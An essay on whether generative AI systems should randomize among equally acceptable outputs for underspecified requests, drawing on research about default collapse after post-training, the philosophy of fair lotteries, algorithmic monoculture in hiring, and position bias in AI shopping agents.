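# When an AI System Should Randomize Among Acceptable Outputs Rather Than Choose

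## Underspecified requests and how a model fills the gaps

A generative model is an AI system that produces new text or images from a written request (a prompt). Almost every request leaves something out. The request "a CEO in the United States" specifies only a job and a country, but an image generator must also give the person an apparent gender, an apparent age and a skin colour. A request is underspecified when it leaves open a detail that the output must settle.

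How a model fills the gap hardly matters for one person who wants one picture. It matters more when many people send the same request, because the rule that fills the gap then also determines who appears in all of those pictures. The model could produce the same sort of CEO for everyone, draw at random with odds that somebody would have to set, or ask the user. It is hard to say which of these is fair, partly because the usual test of a model's output, whether it is correct, doesn't apply. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models for exactly this character, 30 times each, and coded between 77% and 100% of the results as women. They point out that an invented character has no true gender for a model to get wrong. No single output is an error, so any unfairness lies in the pattern over many outputs, or in how the model came to produce one output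 rather than another.

### Where the gaps come from

Users can't close the gaps by writing longer requests. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) explain in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that any description of reasonable length omits most of what an image has to contain. Descriptions rarely mention that the people in a scene are wearing clothes, or where the light comes from, because these details go without saying. Other details are implied but not named, such as the tool a monkey is using to cut a cake. Still others depend on a country that the request may not mention, such as what counts as breakfast or which side of a car the steering wheel is on. If the CEO request also specified "aged 52, Black, in a grey suit", the model would still have to fill in a hairstyle, a build and an office.

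Ambiguity is a different problem from underspecification. In "the man picked up the bat", one of Hutchinson and colleagues' examples, the bat is either an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the writer almost certainly meant one of the two. So there is a right answer, even if the model has no way to find it. A user who asks for an image of a CEO may have nobody in particular in mind, but someone making a slide about their own company probably does, and the request reads the same in both cases.

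### From many possible outputs to one

For each request, a generative model assigns a probability to every output it could produce. Together, these probabilities are its output distribution. Zheng and colleagues write this as $Y \sim M(\cdot \mid G, R, S)$, meaning that the output $Y$ is drawn from the model $M$, given a place $G$, a role $R$ and a setting $S$ (the format and type of prompt).

The part after the bar matters because figures pooled over many requests can hide what happens on any one of them. A model that drew every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman could still draw equal numbers of men and women overall. Google's report on its image generator, *Imagen 3* (2024), addresses this by also counting the prompts for which every image fell into a single category. For perceived gender, that share fell from 50% of prompts with Imagen 2 to about 15% with Imagen 3, while the pooled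 share of masculine-looking people fell only from 67.3% to 62.5%.

A language model draws one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose the text so far is "The CEO picked up", and the model gives "his" a probability of 0.8 and "her" a probability of 0.2. The software generates a number between 0 and 1, and the model writes "his" if the number is below 0.8 and "her" otherwise. The number looks random, but a formula computes it from an initial value called the random seed, so the same seed with the same model, prompt and settings gives the same word again. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, use the seed to make random noise, which they then refine step by step into a picture.

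Whoever runs a language model can also change the odds before the draw, with a setting called temperature. At temperature $T$, an option that had probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the probabilities stay at 0.8 for "his" and 0.2 for "her". At $T = 0.5$, the exponent is 2, so they become 0.64 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum (0.68) gives about 0.94 and 0.06. At $T = 2$, the exponent is one half, so we take the square roots, about 0.894 and 0.447, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.67 and 0.33. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of "his" approaches 1. The output depends on both the seed and the temperature, so a random number of 0.9 produces "her" at $T = 1$ but "his" at $T = 0.5$.

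Temperature gives only coarse control over the odds. It never changes the order of the options, so "his" stays more likely than "her" however high $T$ goes, and no setting can give "his" odds of 0.4 and "her" 0.6. It also applies to every token, so a setting high enough to even out the pronouns makes nonsensical words more likely too. The gender may also be settled before the pronoun, when the model samples a name. Once it has written "Margaret", "her" is close to certain.

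The probabilities come from training. A base model first learns to predict text that people have written. Developers then post-train it, commonly by collecting people's judgements of its outputs and making outputs with a higher score (the reward) more likely. According to *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), the standard method's target probability for an output is its old probability times exp(β × reward), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. A larger β makes differences in reward change the probabilities more. If two outputs start at 0.5 each and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one rises to 0.73 with β = 10 and to 0.993 with β = 50.

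So a slight majority among the people who judged the outputs can become close to a rule. Dierking and colleagues call the result default collapse, in which a model's answers to an underspecified prompt concentrate on one perspective and rarely express another. Variation in details the judges didn't care about may also be lost in practice, even though the formula leaves the relative odds of two outputs unchanged if they earn exactly the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training for expected reward inherently narrows outputs, and cites reports of narrowing where several responses were valid.

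Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured output variety across 15 tasks in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. The two versions that went through every stage of post-training kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety in meaning. Sixteen answers to the same prompt amounted to roughly 1.8 distinct ones, down from about 3.4. Part of the drop comes from the model making fewer mistakes, since wrong answers are varied too. But on a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. Raising the temperature doesn't recover the lost variety, according to earlier work the paper cites.

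### Choosing, picking and drawing lots

The acceptable set is the set of all outputs that would satisfy a request, none of them clearly better than another. For the CEO request, a picture of a farmer is outside the set, while pictures of a woman of 40 and a man of 60 are both inside it, as far as anyone can tell from the words. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) also uses "CEO" as an example. It argues that fairness is hard to define for generative models mainly because this set is enormous, so there is no single right answer to measure against, as there is for a conventional classifier.

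If selecting requires a reason, how can anyone select from such a set? The traditional illustration is Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands exactly midway between two identical piles of hay. It has an excellent reason to eat but starves because it has no reason to choose one pile over the other.

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser handled such cases in *Picking and Choosing* (1977) by separating two kinds of selection. Choosing among options means selecting one for a reason that favours it. In their words, quoted in the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, the act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". Picking means selecting when no reason favours any option, and people do it all the time. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest offered a bowl of candies that look identical, who may take only one and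 would rather have one than none. The same essay warns against treating picking as trivial, since reasons can balance even when a good deal is at stake.

A model that produces some CEO or other for no particular reason isn't necessarily impartial, because picking without a reason can still follow a pattern. A guest who picks a candy for no reason may still take the nearest one every time. Leibniz thought that whenever a person seems to select between equals, perceptions too faint to notice tip the balance.

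Image generators have similar habits. For *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) generated 720,000 images with 12 models, using prompts that left an attribute open. They scored how evenly the images spread over the attribute's possible values, using a normalized entropy that is 0 when every image has the same value and 1 when the spread is perfectly even. (The pronoun example's 0.8/0.2 split would score 0.72, and the 0.94/0.06 split would score 0.32.) The average for single prompts was 0.44. In one example, 98% of the cookies were round, and in another, one model consistently made the princess at a children's party white. Rassin and colleagues trace much of this to training captions that are themselves underspecified. If the caption under a photograph of a round cookie just reads "cookie", the model learns to produce round cookies for the bare word, presumably without anyone at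 the companies having chosen that default.

A lottery selects an option by random draw with set odds, equal or weighted, which makes it different from both choosing and picking. Someone has to fix the odds in advance and may well have reasons for them, but no reason singles out the winning option. Anyone who knows the odds can check a long run of results against them, which is impossible with a habit that has no stated odds. In *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, Peter Stone (2014) lists picking and randomizing as separate ways of deciding once reasons run out, alongside deferring and judging. He also distinguishes picking from a formal lottery, such as a coin toss, in *The Concept of Picking*. A model that samples its answer doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it makes a random draw but the odds are usually whatever training produced.

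### What a model can do with an open detail

For the CEO request, the possible responses are these:

- Give everyone the same default. This may be the best guess, the single most probable option. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instructs an image assistant to fill in "the most likely choice" wherever the user never specified something visually important. A default can also give way once more is known, as when a recipe assistant that normally suggests dishes with meat learns that the user is vegan.
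- Draw at random, either from the model's own output distribution or with odds that someone has stated. In the system that *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes, the user declares the shares, for instance equal shares of three skin-tone groups, and a language model rewrites a request for a doctor into one prompt for each group. With a batch of images this works more like a quota. For a single image, the declared shares would have to serve as the odds of a draw.
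- Ask the user. The image assistant just mentioned has to decide, before it produces anything, whether to put one more question. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which deals with ambiguous questions about images, has a strict test for what counts as asking: a response that has already committed itself to one reading before the question doesn't pass.
- Produce several outputs and let the user take one. Hutchinson and colleagues propose a set of diverse images, and *AmbiSteer* has a separate instruction for listing possible answers.
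- Leave the detail open. Hutchinson and colleagues also suggest images that are visually ambiguous, which for a CEO might mean a silhouette or a figure seen from behind. This is easier in text, where a story need never mention skin colour. Zheng and colleagues record such outputs separately, as ones that show no category.

A system can combine these approaches, as the image assistant does when it asks about important details that are unclear and guesses the rest. But it can't ask about everything, and a user who wanted a quick picture may not want to look through twelve, so for some details the system must either use a default or choose at random. Randomizing is appealing because it doesn't make the same kind of person the CEO every time. But the system needs odds to randomize, and a user who receives one picture sees neither those odds nor the pictures other people received, so it is unclear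 whether randomizing solves the fairness problem or hides it.

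## Why a lottery can be fair

Philosophers usually discuss the fairness of lotteries using a medical case. A hospital has one kidney to transplant and two patients, Ann and Bryant, who will both die without it. They are the same age, they would gain equally from the operation, and neither deserves it more. Many people think the doctor should toss a coin. But one patient will live and the other will die whether the doctor tosses a coin or just picks one of them, so it isn't obvious what the toss adds.

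Philosophers disagree about why a lottery can be fair, but their accounts share some conditions. The good can't be divided, and more people have a claim to it than can receive it. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, reports widespread agreement on both points. There must also be no decisive reason to favour one claimant over another. If Ann and Bryant both need a kidney but Bryant's body would reject it, Ann should have it. Finally, the lottery must not be rigged, since a doctor who secretly loads the coin in Ann's favour has really chosen Ann.

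Whether a good can be divided depends on what it is for. Half a donor heart is useless to a patient, but Sharadin (2016) points out in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* that it may be adequate for research. Similarly, $1,000 is easy to split unless someone needs exactly that amount for a life-saving treatment. People can also share some goods over time. In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders (2008) gives the example of two drivers who use one parking place on alternate days. This wouldn't work for a kidney and would hardly be practical for a school place.

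### Broome's argument from claims

The philosopher John Broome gave the best-known defence of lotteries in *Fairness* (1990). His defence begins with claims. A person has a claim to a good when the reason for giving it to them is also a duty owed to them. *Fairness as comparative desert* (Wu, 2022) contrasts claims with reasons that are only about doing good. A parent who wins a laptop in a raffle might give it to their daughter because she will use it to design a game that her brother will also enjoy. That is a good reason, but the parent doesn't owe her the laptop, whereas the doctor does owe something to both Ann and Bryant.

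Broome never gives a full list of where claims come from. Need, rights and debts of gratitude can all be sources, but needing something doesn't always give someone a claim to it. In an example from Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly*, someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour they have helped, but not on everyone who owns an onion.

The next premise is that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If Ann and Bryant have equal claims, they should get equal amounts. This makes fairness purely comparative. Broome accepts the odd consequence that throwing the kidney away would be perfectly fair, because both patients would get nothing.

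Piller, who defends Broome, imagines a teacher who marks every student's essay by rolling dice. The teacher treats all the students alike, so on Broome's theory none of them can complain of unfairness. Piller agrees that they have a complaint, but would call the marking unjust rather than unfair. He illustrates the distinction with a story about Sidney Morgenbesser, the philosopher who co-wrote *Picking and Choosing*. The police beat Morgenbesser during the 1968 protests at Columbia University, and he supposedly said afterwards that it was unjust but not unfair, because everyone got beaten. I suspect many people would use "unfair" for both complaints. Whatever we call them, they are different, and a lottery addresses only the comparative one, which is about how someone is treated relative to others.

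Since the kidney can't be split, the doctor can satisfy both claims equally only by wasting it. Broome adds that an equal chance gives each patient "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Wasting the kidney is therefore the fairest option, followed by tossing a coin and then by simply giving it to Ann. The coin toss and giving it to Ann each save one life, while wasting it saves none. So the coin toss is better than simply giving the kidney to Ann, and it is also better than wasting it as long as saving a life matters more than the unfairness that remains after the toss.

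The result of that last comparison can change when less is at stake. Piller describes siblings who can't agree on a family outing and would rather stay at home than see the other win the draw. Broome also thinks the overall good can outweigh fairness as a reason against a lottery. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he holds that a rescuer who can save either five people or one should save the five without tossing a coin, although tossing it would be fairer.

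### Unequal claims and weighted lotteries

Now suppose that the two claims differ. If the strengths of everyone's claims are $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$, then on Broome's theory, as Sharadin formalizes it, person $i$ should win with probability

$$\frac{s_i}{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}$$

If Ann's claim is twice as strong as Bryant's, she gets a 2/3 chance and he gets 1/3. If they were claiming something divisible, such as grain, the same formula would give her two thirds of it.

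Broome argues that the kidney should not automatically go to the person with the stronger claim, because weaker claims also require some satisfaction. If Bryant's need were equal to Ann's, his fair chance would be 50%. It seems implausible that this chance should drop to zero because he is very slightly less needy.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected with a case of very unequal claims. One person needs a medicine to save their life, and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life is a thousand times more important, a weighted lottery would give the second person about one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine. Hooker thinks it is completely fair to skip the lottery and give the medicine to the person with the stronger claim.

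Piller replies that a lottery can be fair or unfair in two respects, the chances it gives and the result it produces, and that Broome's theory leaves us to weigh one against the other. If two people have claims of 51 and 49, skipping the lottery cuts the weaker claimant's chance from 49% to zero, which is seriously unfair as a procedure, while a win for the weaker claimant would be only slightly unfair as a result. If the claims are 90 and 10, the weaker claimant loses only a 10% chance without the lottery, and a win for that person would be very unfair. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only when the claims are close. Broome recommended lotteries for claims that are "equal or roughly equal".

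In one of Wu's cases, a kidney would give Mary 19 more years and Larry one, so a weighted lottery would give them chances of 19/20 and 1/20. In another, Carla would gain 11 years and Karl nine, so their chances would be 11/20 and 9/20. Wu finds a lottery appropriate for Carla and Karl but thinks Mary should get the kidney without one, since she stands to lose so much.

The years of life that a lottery wastes on average can't explain this, because they are the same in both cases. For Mary and Larry, the expected gain from the lottery is (19/20 × 19) + (1/20 × 1) = 18.1 years, which is 0.9 less than giving Mary the kidney. For Carla and Karl, it is (11/20 × 11) + (9/20 × 9) = 10.1 years, which is also 0.9 less than giving it to Carla. But the lottery gives Karl a 45% chance and Larry only a 5% chance, and two years are lost if Karl wins, compared with 18 if Larry does. I think these differences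 support Piller's way of reading the theory.

#### Can anyone calculate the odds?

All these examples work only if we can put numbers on claims. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood argued that we usually can't. We may be sure that losing an arm gives someone a stronger claim to a medicine than losing a finger does, but to weight a lottery we need to know how much stronger, and nobody seems able to say. They concluded that fairness can't require weighted lotteries, because it can't require the impossible.

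Sharadin replies that the formula needs only relative strengths. If Ann and Amy will both die without the medicine, we can give each of them a half without knowing how strong a claim to life is. The objection would also apply to dividing grain fairly, which requires relative strengths too, yet hardly anyone concludes that there is no fair way to divide grain. And even if we can't measure claims, that only shows that we are not in a position to do what fairness requires. Bayesian theories of rationality likewise tell people to update exact degrees of belief, which few people know they have, and the usual response is to look for a workable approximation.

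Sharadin's reply saves the principle, but it doesn't help someone who has to set the odds when an arm is at stake for one person and a finger for another. The rival rule, which gives the good to whoever has the stronger claim, is still easier to apply to an indivisible good, because it requires only a ranking of the claims.

Piller suggests a way to run the lottery anyway. If the person who would lose an arm should have a chance somewhere between about 75% and 98%, we could pick a number from that range at random and use it as their chance. But if every number in the range is equally likely, their overall chance is the midpoint, 86.5%. So the extra draw is equivalent to using that exact weight, and we have no better reason to choose 86.5% than 80% or 90%.

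#### Chances as a tie-breaker

Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, accepts that chances matter to fairness but holds that they should affect the decision only when the results would be equally fair. Carla's claim to the kidney is stronger than Karl's, so she should get it, even though Karl loses his 45% chance. Between Ann and Bryant, the results are equally fair, so the coin toss decides.

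Broome would reply that this makes the fairness of a lottery too fragile. In another of Wu's cases, Carla would live just three days longer than Karl. If those three days strengthen her claim at all, Lazenby's ordering gives her the kidney without a lottery. Lazenby could answer that three days don't affect the strength of a claim, which is plausible, and Wu also calls the difference morally irrelevant. But then Karl's chance depends heavily on where differences start to count, and at that point it would still fall from a half to nothing.

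Lazenby does think chances have some value, though. Suppose Ann had a chance at a kidney yesterday and lost, and today the hospital has one chance to give to either her or Bryant. Giving it to Bryant seems fairer, which is hard to explain unless Ann already received something of value yesterday, even though she didn't get a kidney.

### Is a chance worth anything to the loser?

Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubts that she received anything, and doubts more generally that we have a duty to hold lotteries. Imagine several hungry people and one can of food. We could give everyone a can opener and then allocate the can, or we could give one person both the can and an opener. In the first case, everyone should want an opener, because the can is no use without one. It would still be cruel to tell the losers that at least they got an opener. Similarly, wanting a better chance within a lottery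 doesn't show that the chance is a benefit that other procedures fail to provide.

Henning's other main example compares a coin toss with a rescuer who will save whoever's name is already on a piece of paper. Bryant doesn't know whose name it is and thinks it is as likely to be his as the other person's. He has no selfish reason to pay for the coin toss instead, since his prospect of survival is 50% either way. Saying that the coin toss also gives him a chance, as something extra, counts the same 50% twice. Once Bryant has lost, the chance he had is no use to him. If the authorities offered to cancel the result and hold a new draw with much worse odds for him, he would be foolish to refuse.

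Saunders argues that the chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, because almost everyone would rather have a chance than none. Henning agrees that people have this preference but thinks the value of the kidney fully explains it. According to a review of Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone also objects that if a chance made up for not getting the kidney, we would owe a greater chance to the loser than to the winner, which no procedure can arrange.

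Piller thinks all of this misunderstands Broome. Fairness requires treating equal claims equally, and the coin toss partly satisfies that requirement because the doctor treats Ann and Bryant equally in one respect, by giving them the same odds. The toss doesn't give them a substitute for the kidney. Bryant may be no better off for having had a 50% chance, just as he would be no better off if the doctor had treated them equally by throwing the kidney away.

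I find this version of the argument more convincing, and most of Henning's examples don't refute it. But it needs an explanation of why giving people equal odds is a relevant kind of equal treatment when giving them equal can openers is not. Presumably this is because can openers don't affect who gets the food, whereas the odds are how the procedure responds to each person's claim.

### Keeping bad reasons out

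In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, Stone (2010) finds the same idea behind the standard arguments for lotteries, which appeal to indeterminacy, fairness and incentives. Choosing by lottery doesn't use reasons, so bad reasons can't affect the decision. Stone calls this the sanitizing effect, and it explains the coin toss without relying on the value of chances. If the doctor tosses a coin, it doesn't matter whether the doctor finds Ann more likeable or dislikes Bryant's accent.

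The idea also covers cases where nobody's life is at stake. Stone (2008), in *On Fair Lotteries*, recalls that James Watson and Francis Crick tossed a coin to decide whose name would come first on a paper about DNA. But a lottery excludes good reasons as well as bad ones, so Stone recommends one only when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good. He also requires the doctor to satisfy stronger claims before weaker ones, so on his account, unlike Broome's, Karl is not entered in the lottery.

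But many other procedures also exclude bad reasons. In one that Henning adapts from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, a doctor draws a random day of the year and saves the person whose birthday comes next. A doctor who doesn't know the birthdays can't use this to favour anyone. But if Ann's birthday is a week before Bryant's, he is saved only if the draw lands on one of seven days, so his chance is about 2% and hers is about 98%. If all that matters is excluding bad reasons, this procedure is as fair as a coin toss. Most people would say that Bryant has a complaint, and Stone's principle doesn't explain what it is.

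Henning goes further and argues that the doctor could simply pick someone. A rescuer who turns out to pick the person in the brightest shirt 99 times out of 100 hasn't treated the shirt as a mark of worth. Henning accepts that biases about race or sex are different and should be kept out. A coin would keep them out of the final choice, but by then a sexist doctor has probably already misjudged whether a woman needs the kidney as much as a man does, and the coin can't correct that.

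Another advantage of a coin toss over picking is that other people can see how the doctor decided. Henning thinks this matters for public institutions, but that they could do better than a new toss for every case. Suppose a hospital will repeatedly have to choose between saving a man and saving a woman with equal claims. It could toss a coin once to decide whether a woman or a man comes first, and then alternate, which still gives everyone an equal chance. After ten cases, the hospital will have saved exactly five women and five men. Ten separate tosses would give an even split only about 25% of the time, and would favour one sex by at least eight to two about 11% of the time.

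#### Natural lotteries

Saunders combines the two explanations in an article on the decision by Brighton and Hove council, in England, to allocate some school places by lottery, which caused a public outcry. Selecting the most able children doesn't break a tie between equal claims, because it treats the claims as unequal. An auction would favour children with rich parents. A lottery keeps such influences out and gives each child an equal chance, which Saunders regards as second best to a place.

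The chances need only be equal as far as anyone can tell. If someone has already tossed a coin and covered it, the result is fixed, but calling heads or tails is still fair. Even a biased coin will do, as long as the person calling doesn't know which side it favors.

A fair lottery may not require us to toss anything. Saunders uses "natural lottery" for leaving goods where they happen to fall, on the assumption that nobody can predict where that will be. For example, if something valuable is falling from the sky, two people might agree that whoever it lands closest to can keep it. Allocating school places by distance from home isn't random in the way the argument requires, because families with enough money can move closer to a popular school.

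Saunders also gives the example of a school that always admits the white child when a white child and a black child have equal claims. The economist John Harsanyi proposed judging policies as if we had an equal chance of being anyone in society. By that test, each child has a 50% chance of a place and nobody is wronged. Saunders replies that no such draw took place. The children's skin colours were already fixed, so the black child was never going to get in. Where we suspect that a natural lottery may be biased like this, Saunders thinks we have reason to construct an artificial one.

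### What the loser can be told

Spiekermann argues that lotteries with equal odds aren't all equally good, because they give the loser different reasons to accept the result. After a coin toss, the doctor can truthfully tell Bryant that he could easily have won, since a slight change in the toss would have reversed the result.

Compare this with a lottery that reuses old numbers. When two people who are now 50 applied to university, a random draw gave each of them a number, which also decided the city they studied in. Everyone has since forgotten the numbers. If we now give a scarce good to whoever had the lower one, the odds are equal as far as anyone knows, and the original draw was random. But telling the loser that they could easily have won is not very convincing, because to have had a much lower number they would have had to study in another city, make different friends and probably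 become quite a different person.

It can get worse. Suppose that Ann gets the kidney if she was conceived on an even date, and Bryant gets it otherwise. If Ann loses, then she could not have won, because a child conceived on another day would have had different genes and so, on Spiekermann's assumptions, would have been someone else. Bryant could have won easily, because he only needed a stranger's date to be different. From cases like these, Spiekermann derives four things to look for in a lottery:

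- The same person could have won.
- It would have taken only a small change.
- The person who would have won is psychologically similar to the person who lost.
- The explanation is equally good for whichever claimant loses.

One objection is that physical laws may determine every coin toss in advance, so that the loser could never have won either. Spiekermann avoids this problem by defining chance relative to the best evidence anyone could have had beforehand. Nobody could have predicted the result of a proper toss, whereas someone could have looked up the university numbers.

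The philosopher Johann Frick raises a different doubt. If someone offered you a little cash to swap a ticket in a truly random lottery for a scratch card with the same odds, you would have no reason to refuse, even though the card has already won or lost. Spiekermann replies that people can reasonably care how a result came about, and that the loser could at least have picked another card. His reply seems right, but it supports a fairly modest conclusion. Spiekermann grants that drawing on the old university numbers is not unfair, since it treats both people alike. But it gives the loser a weaker reason to accept the result than a coin toss, which is easy to arrange.

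## Who has a claim on what a model produces

The argument for tossing a coin between Ann and Bryant starts from the fact that they both have a claim to the kidney. A request for a picture of a CEO doesn't obviously put anyone in their position. The people the model might draw don't exist, so they can't gain from being drawn or lose from being left out. The person who asked has an interest in a suitable picture but competes with nobody for it.

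Other underspecified requests do affect people. If a user asks for a good stapler, plumber or novelist, many answers may be acceptable, and whoever the model names gets a sale or a reader that someone else could have had. More is at stake when an employer asks a model which applicants to interview, and researchers have developed the case for lotteries most fully for hiring.

### Job applicants and weighted draws

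Companies that rank applicants with a model usually interview the people with the highest scores, which leaves the person just below the cutoff with no chance at all. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory of claims to this practice. Nobody has a claim to work at a company with no openings, they point out, but an opening gives rise to claims, which may rest on merit, need or desert. They take two conditions from Broome:

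- People with stronger claims should have better chances.
- Weaker claims should keep some chance.

Interviewing only the top scorers breaks both conditions, because everyone below the cutoff has the same chance of an interview, zero, however strong their claim. An equal lottery breaks the first condition, because it gives everyone the same chance regardless of the strength of their claim.

Their own rule fills the places one at a time, each by a lottery with Broome's proportional odds among the people not yet selected. Suppose there are two interviews and three applicants, with claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first draw uses those odds. If the strongest applicant wins it, the other two have chances of 0.6 and 0.4 in the second. Over both rounds, the applicants' chances of an interview are 83.9%, 67.5% and 48.6%. Chances strictly proportional to the claims would be 100%, 60% and 40%, so drawing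 in rounds favours the weakest applicant.

Hooker objects that a lottery is absurd when the claims are very unequal. Jain and colleagues agree when one patient has a 99% chance of surviving and another has a 1% chance, and they propose a partial lottery. If there are places for a quarter of the applicants, the top eighth get one outright, the next quarter enter a weighted lottery for the remaining places, and the rest get nothing. This makes the cutoff less sharp but doesn't remove it. People in the lottery have a 50% chance on average, so the lowest-ranked person in it has a bit less than that, and the next person down has none.

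#### Uncertain scores

Jain and colleagues also argue that scores are too uncertain to justify a strict ranking. They tested this on data about unemployed people in Switzerland, supposing that training programmes should go to those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Among people who received no help, 44% were out of work that long. When three types of model each selected the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of those selected met the target on average, so more than a third of the places would have gone to people who didn't.

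The researchers then retrained each type of model 11 times, each time on a different half of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 versions put in the top quarter got a place, and a weighted lottery assigned the remaining places to people whom only some versions put there. For the random forest models, the lottery decided 32% of the places, yet the share of places that went to the right people fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. The ranking evidently contained little information about the people near the cutoff.

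When estimates are uncertain, an employer may lose little by holding a lottery, but uncertainty isn't itself a reason to hold one. If the best available estimates put two claims at 0.51 and 0.49, an employer who wants to satisfy the stronger claim should still choose the 0.51. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that applicants, unlike Ann and Bryant, differ in merit, and doubt that fairness requires giving weaker applicants a chance. For a single employer, then, the case for a lottery depends on how good Broome's theory is. The case changes when many employers rely on the same estimate, because they all make the same mistakes about the same people.

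Jain and colleagues don't want lotteries everywhere. Defendants in criminal trials don't compete with one another for acquittals, so drawing lots for verdicts would be unfair to all of them.

### When every employer uses the same ranking

Suppose 100 people apply to three employers, and each employer interviews a quarter of them. If all three use one shared ranking, they interview the same 25 people and the other 75 get no interview. If each instead runs its own lottery with equal odds, an applicant has a $0.75^3$, or about 42%, chance of getting no interview. The systemic exclusion rate is the share of people whom every decision-maker turns down.

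| Interviews received | Applicants, shared ranking | Applicants, separate lotteries (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 42 |
| One | 0 | 42 |
| Two | 0 | 14 |
| Three | 25 | 2 |

The lotteries spread the same 75 interviews over more people. They may also lower the quality of the people interviewed, because an equal lottery ignores any information about merit in the ranking. If the employers cooperated, they could spread the interviews further by interviewing 75 different people, which would leave out only 25. Three independent rankings would leave out 42%, the same share as the lotteries.

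The systemic exclusion rate is therefore mainly an argument against sharing one ranking. Buying different models would remove the need for lotteries if the models judged independently, but language models agree far more than independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both missed a question on one multiple-choice set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes. The researchers also had 20 models score real résumés and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms selecting at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none.

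Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) give some idea of how much agreement reflects merit and how much reflects prejudice. They had ten open models, each in a base and a post-trained version, choose between pairs of invented applicants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models selected that person less than half the time. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% after post-training. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing about things other than demographics, probably skills and experience. But post-training also made most of the models less favourable to older applicants, and the exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older group, compared with 14.5% for the younger.

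*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) also found evidence in real hiring data, from about four million applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. The algorithms were older ones, not language models, and on average they recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. Even so, 4% of people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation, which is more than would be expected by chance. In a simulation based on the company's models, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. In an earlier experiment that sent invented résumés to 108 large American firms, the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce.

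#### Interviews and jobs

Hedden and Raghavan think that critics overstate this problem, because people want a job, and once a firm has hired its favourite applicants, the next firm has to hire somebody else, even if it uses the same ranking. If the three employers in the example each hire 25 people, the first takes the top 25, the second takes the next 25, and so on. This leaves 25 people without a job, the same number as separate lotteries would, although sharing a ranking affects who those people are.

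A lottery can also make applicants worse off. Kim and colleagues simulated 60 applicants competing for 30 jobs. The people who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Making 30 applications instead of one raised an applicant's chance of a job about sevenfold when firms ranked people at random, but only about twofold when they shared a model, so random selection favours people who have the time to apply everywhere.

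Hedden and Raghavan also question whether spreading chances among applicants makes those chances fairer. If two applicants ought to have chances of 0.9 and 0.1, giving the job to the stronger one (1 and 0) comes closer to that than tossing a coin (0.5 and 0.5). This is a good objection to equal lotteries, but it doesn't apply to the weighted lotteries that Jain and colleagues recommend.

The point about the number of jobs seems right, but it depends on each person taking only one job. That limit doesn't apply to interviews or to sales, where a single company can sell staplers to everybody.

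### Sellers and shopping agents

An AI shopping agent is a model that compares products for a user and buys one. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an imitation online shop to find out what such agents select. For each of eight kinds of product, the shop showed eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. The researchers deliberately underspecified the instructions, telling the agent that the customer had no particular requirements and that it should buy something suitable for a typical person.

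Purchases often went to a few products, even though the researchers shuffled the products' positions. One fitness watch got 45% of the purchases by Claude Sonnet 4, compared with about 25% by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some stapler brands sold nothing. Human shoppers differ in their preferences, but a popular agent applies the same preferences for all its users. An update to the agent can therefore act like a sudden change in public taste. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially.

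In a second experiment, the researchers varied prices, ratings and labels at random, which let them estimate the effect of position alone. An equal lottery among eight identical products would give each position 12.5% of the purchases. The researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 would instead buy the product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row about 27% of the time. GPT-4.1 favored the top left corner. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect, which persisted when they read a plain text list instead of a web page.

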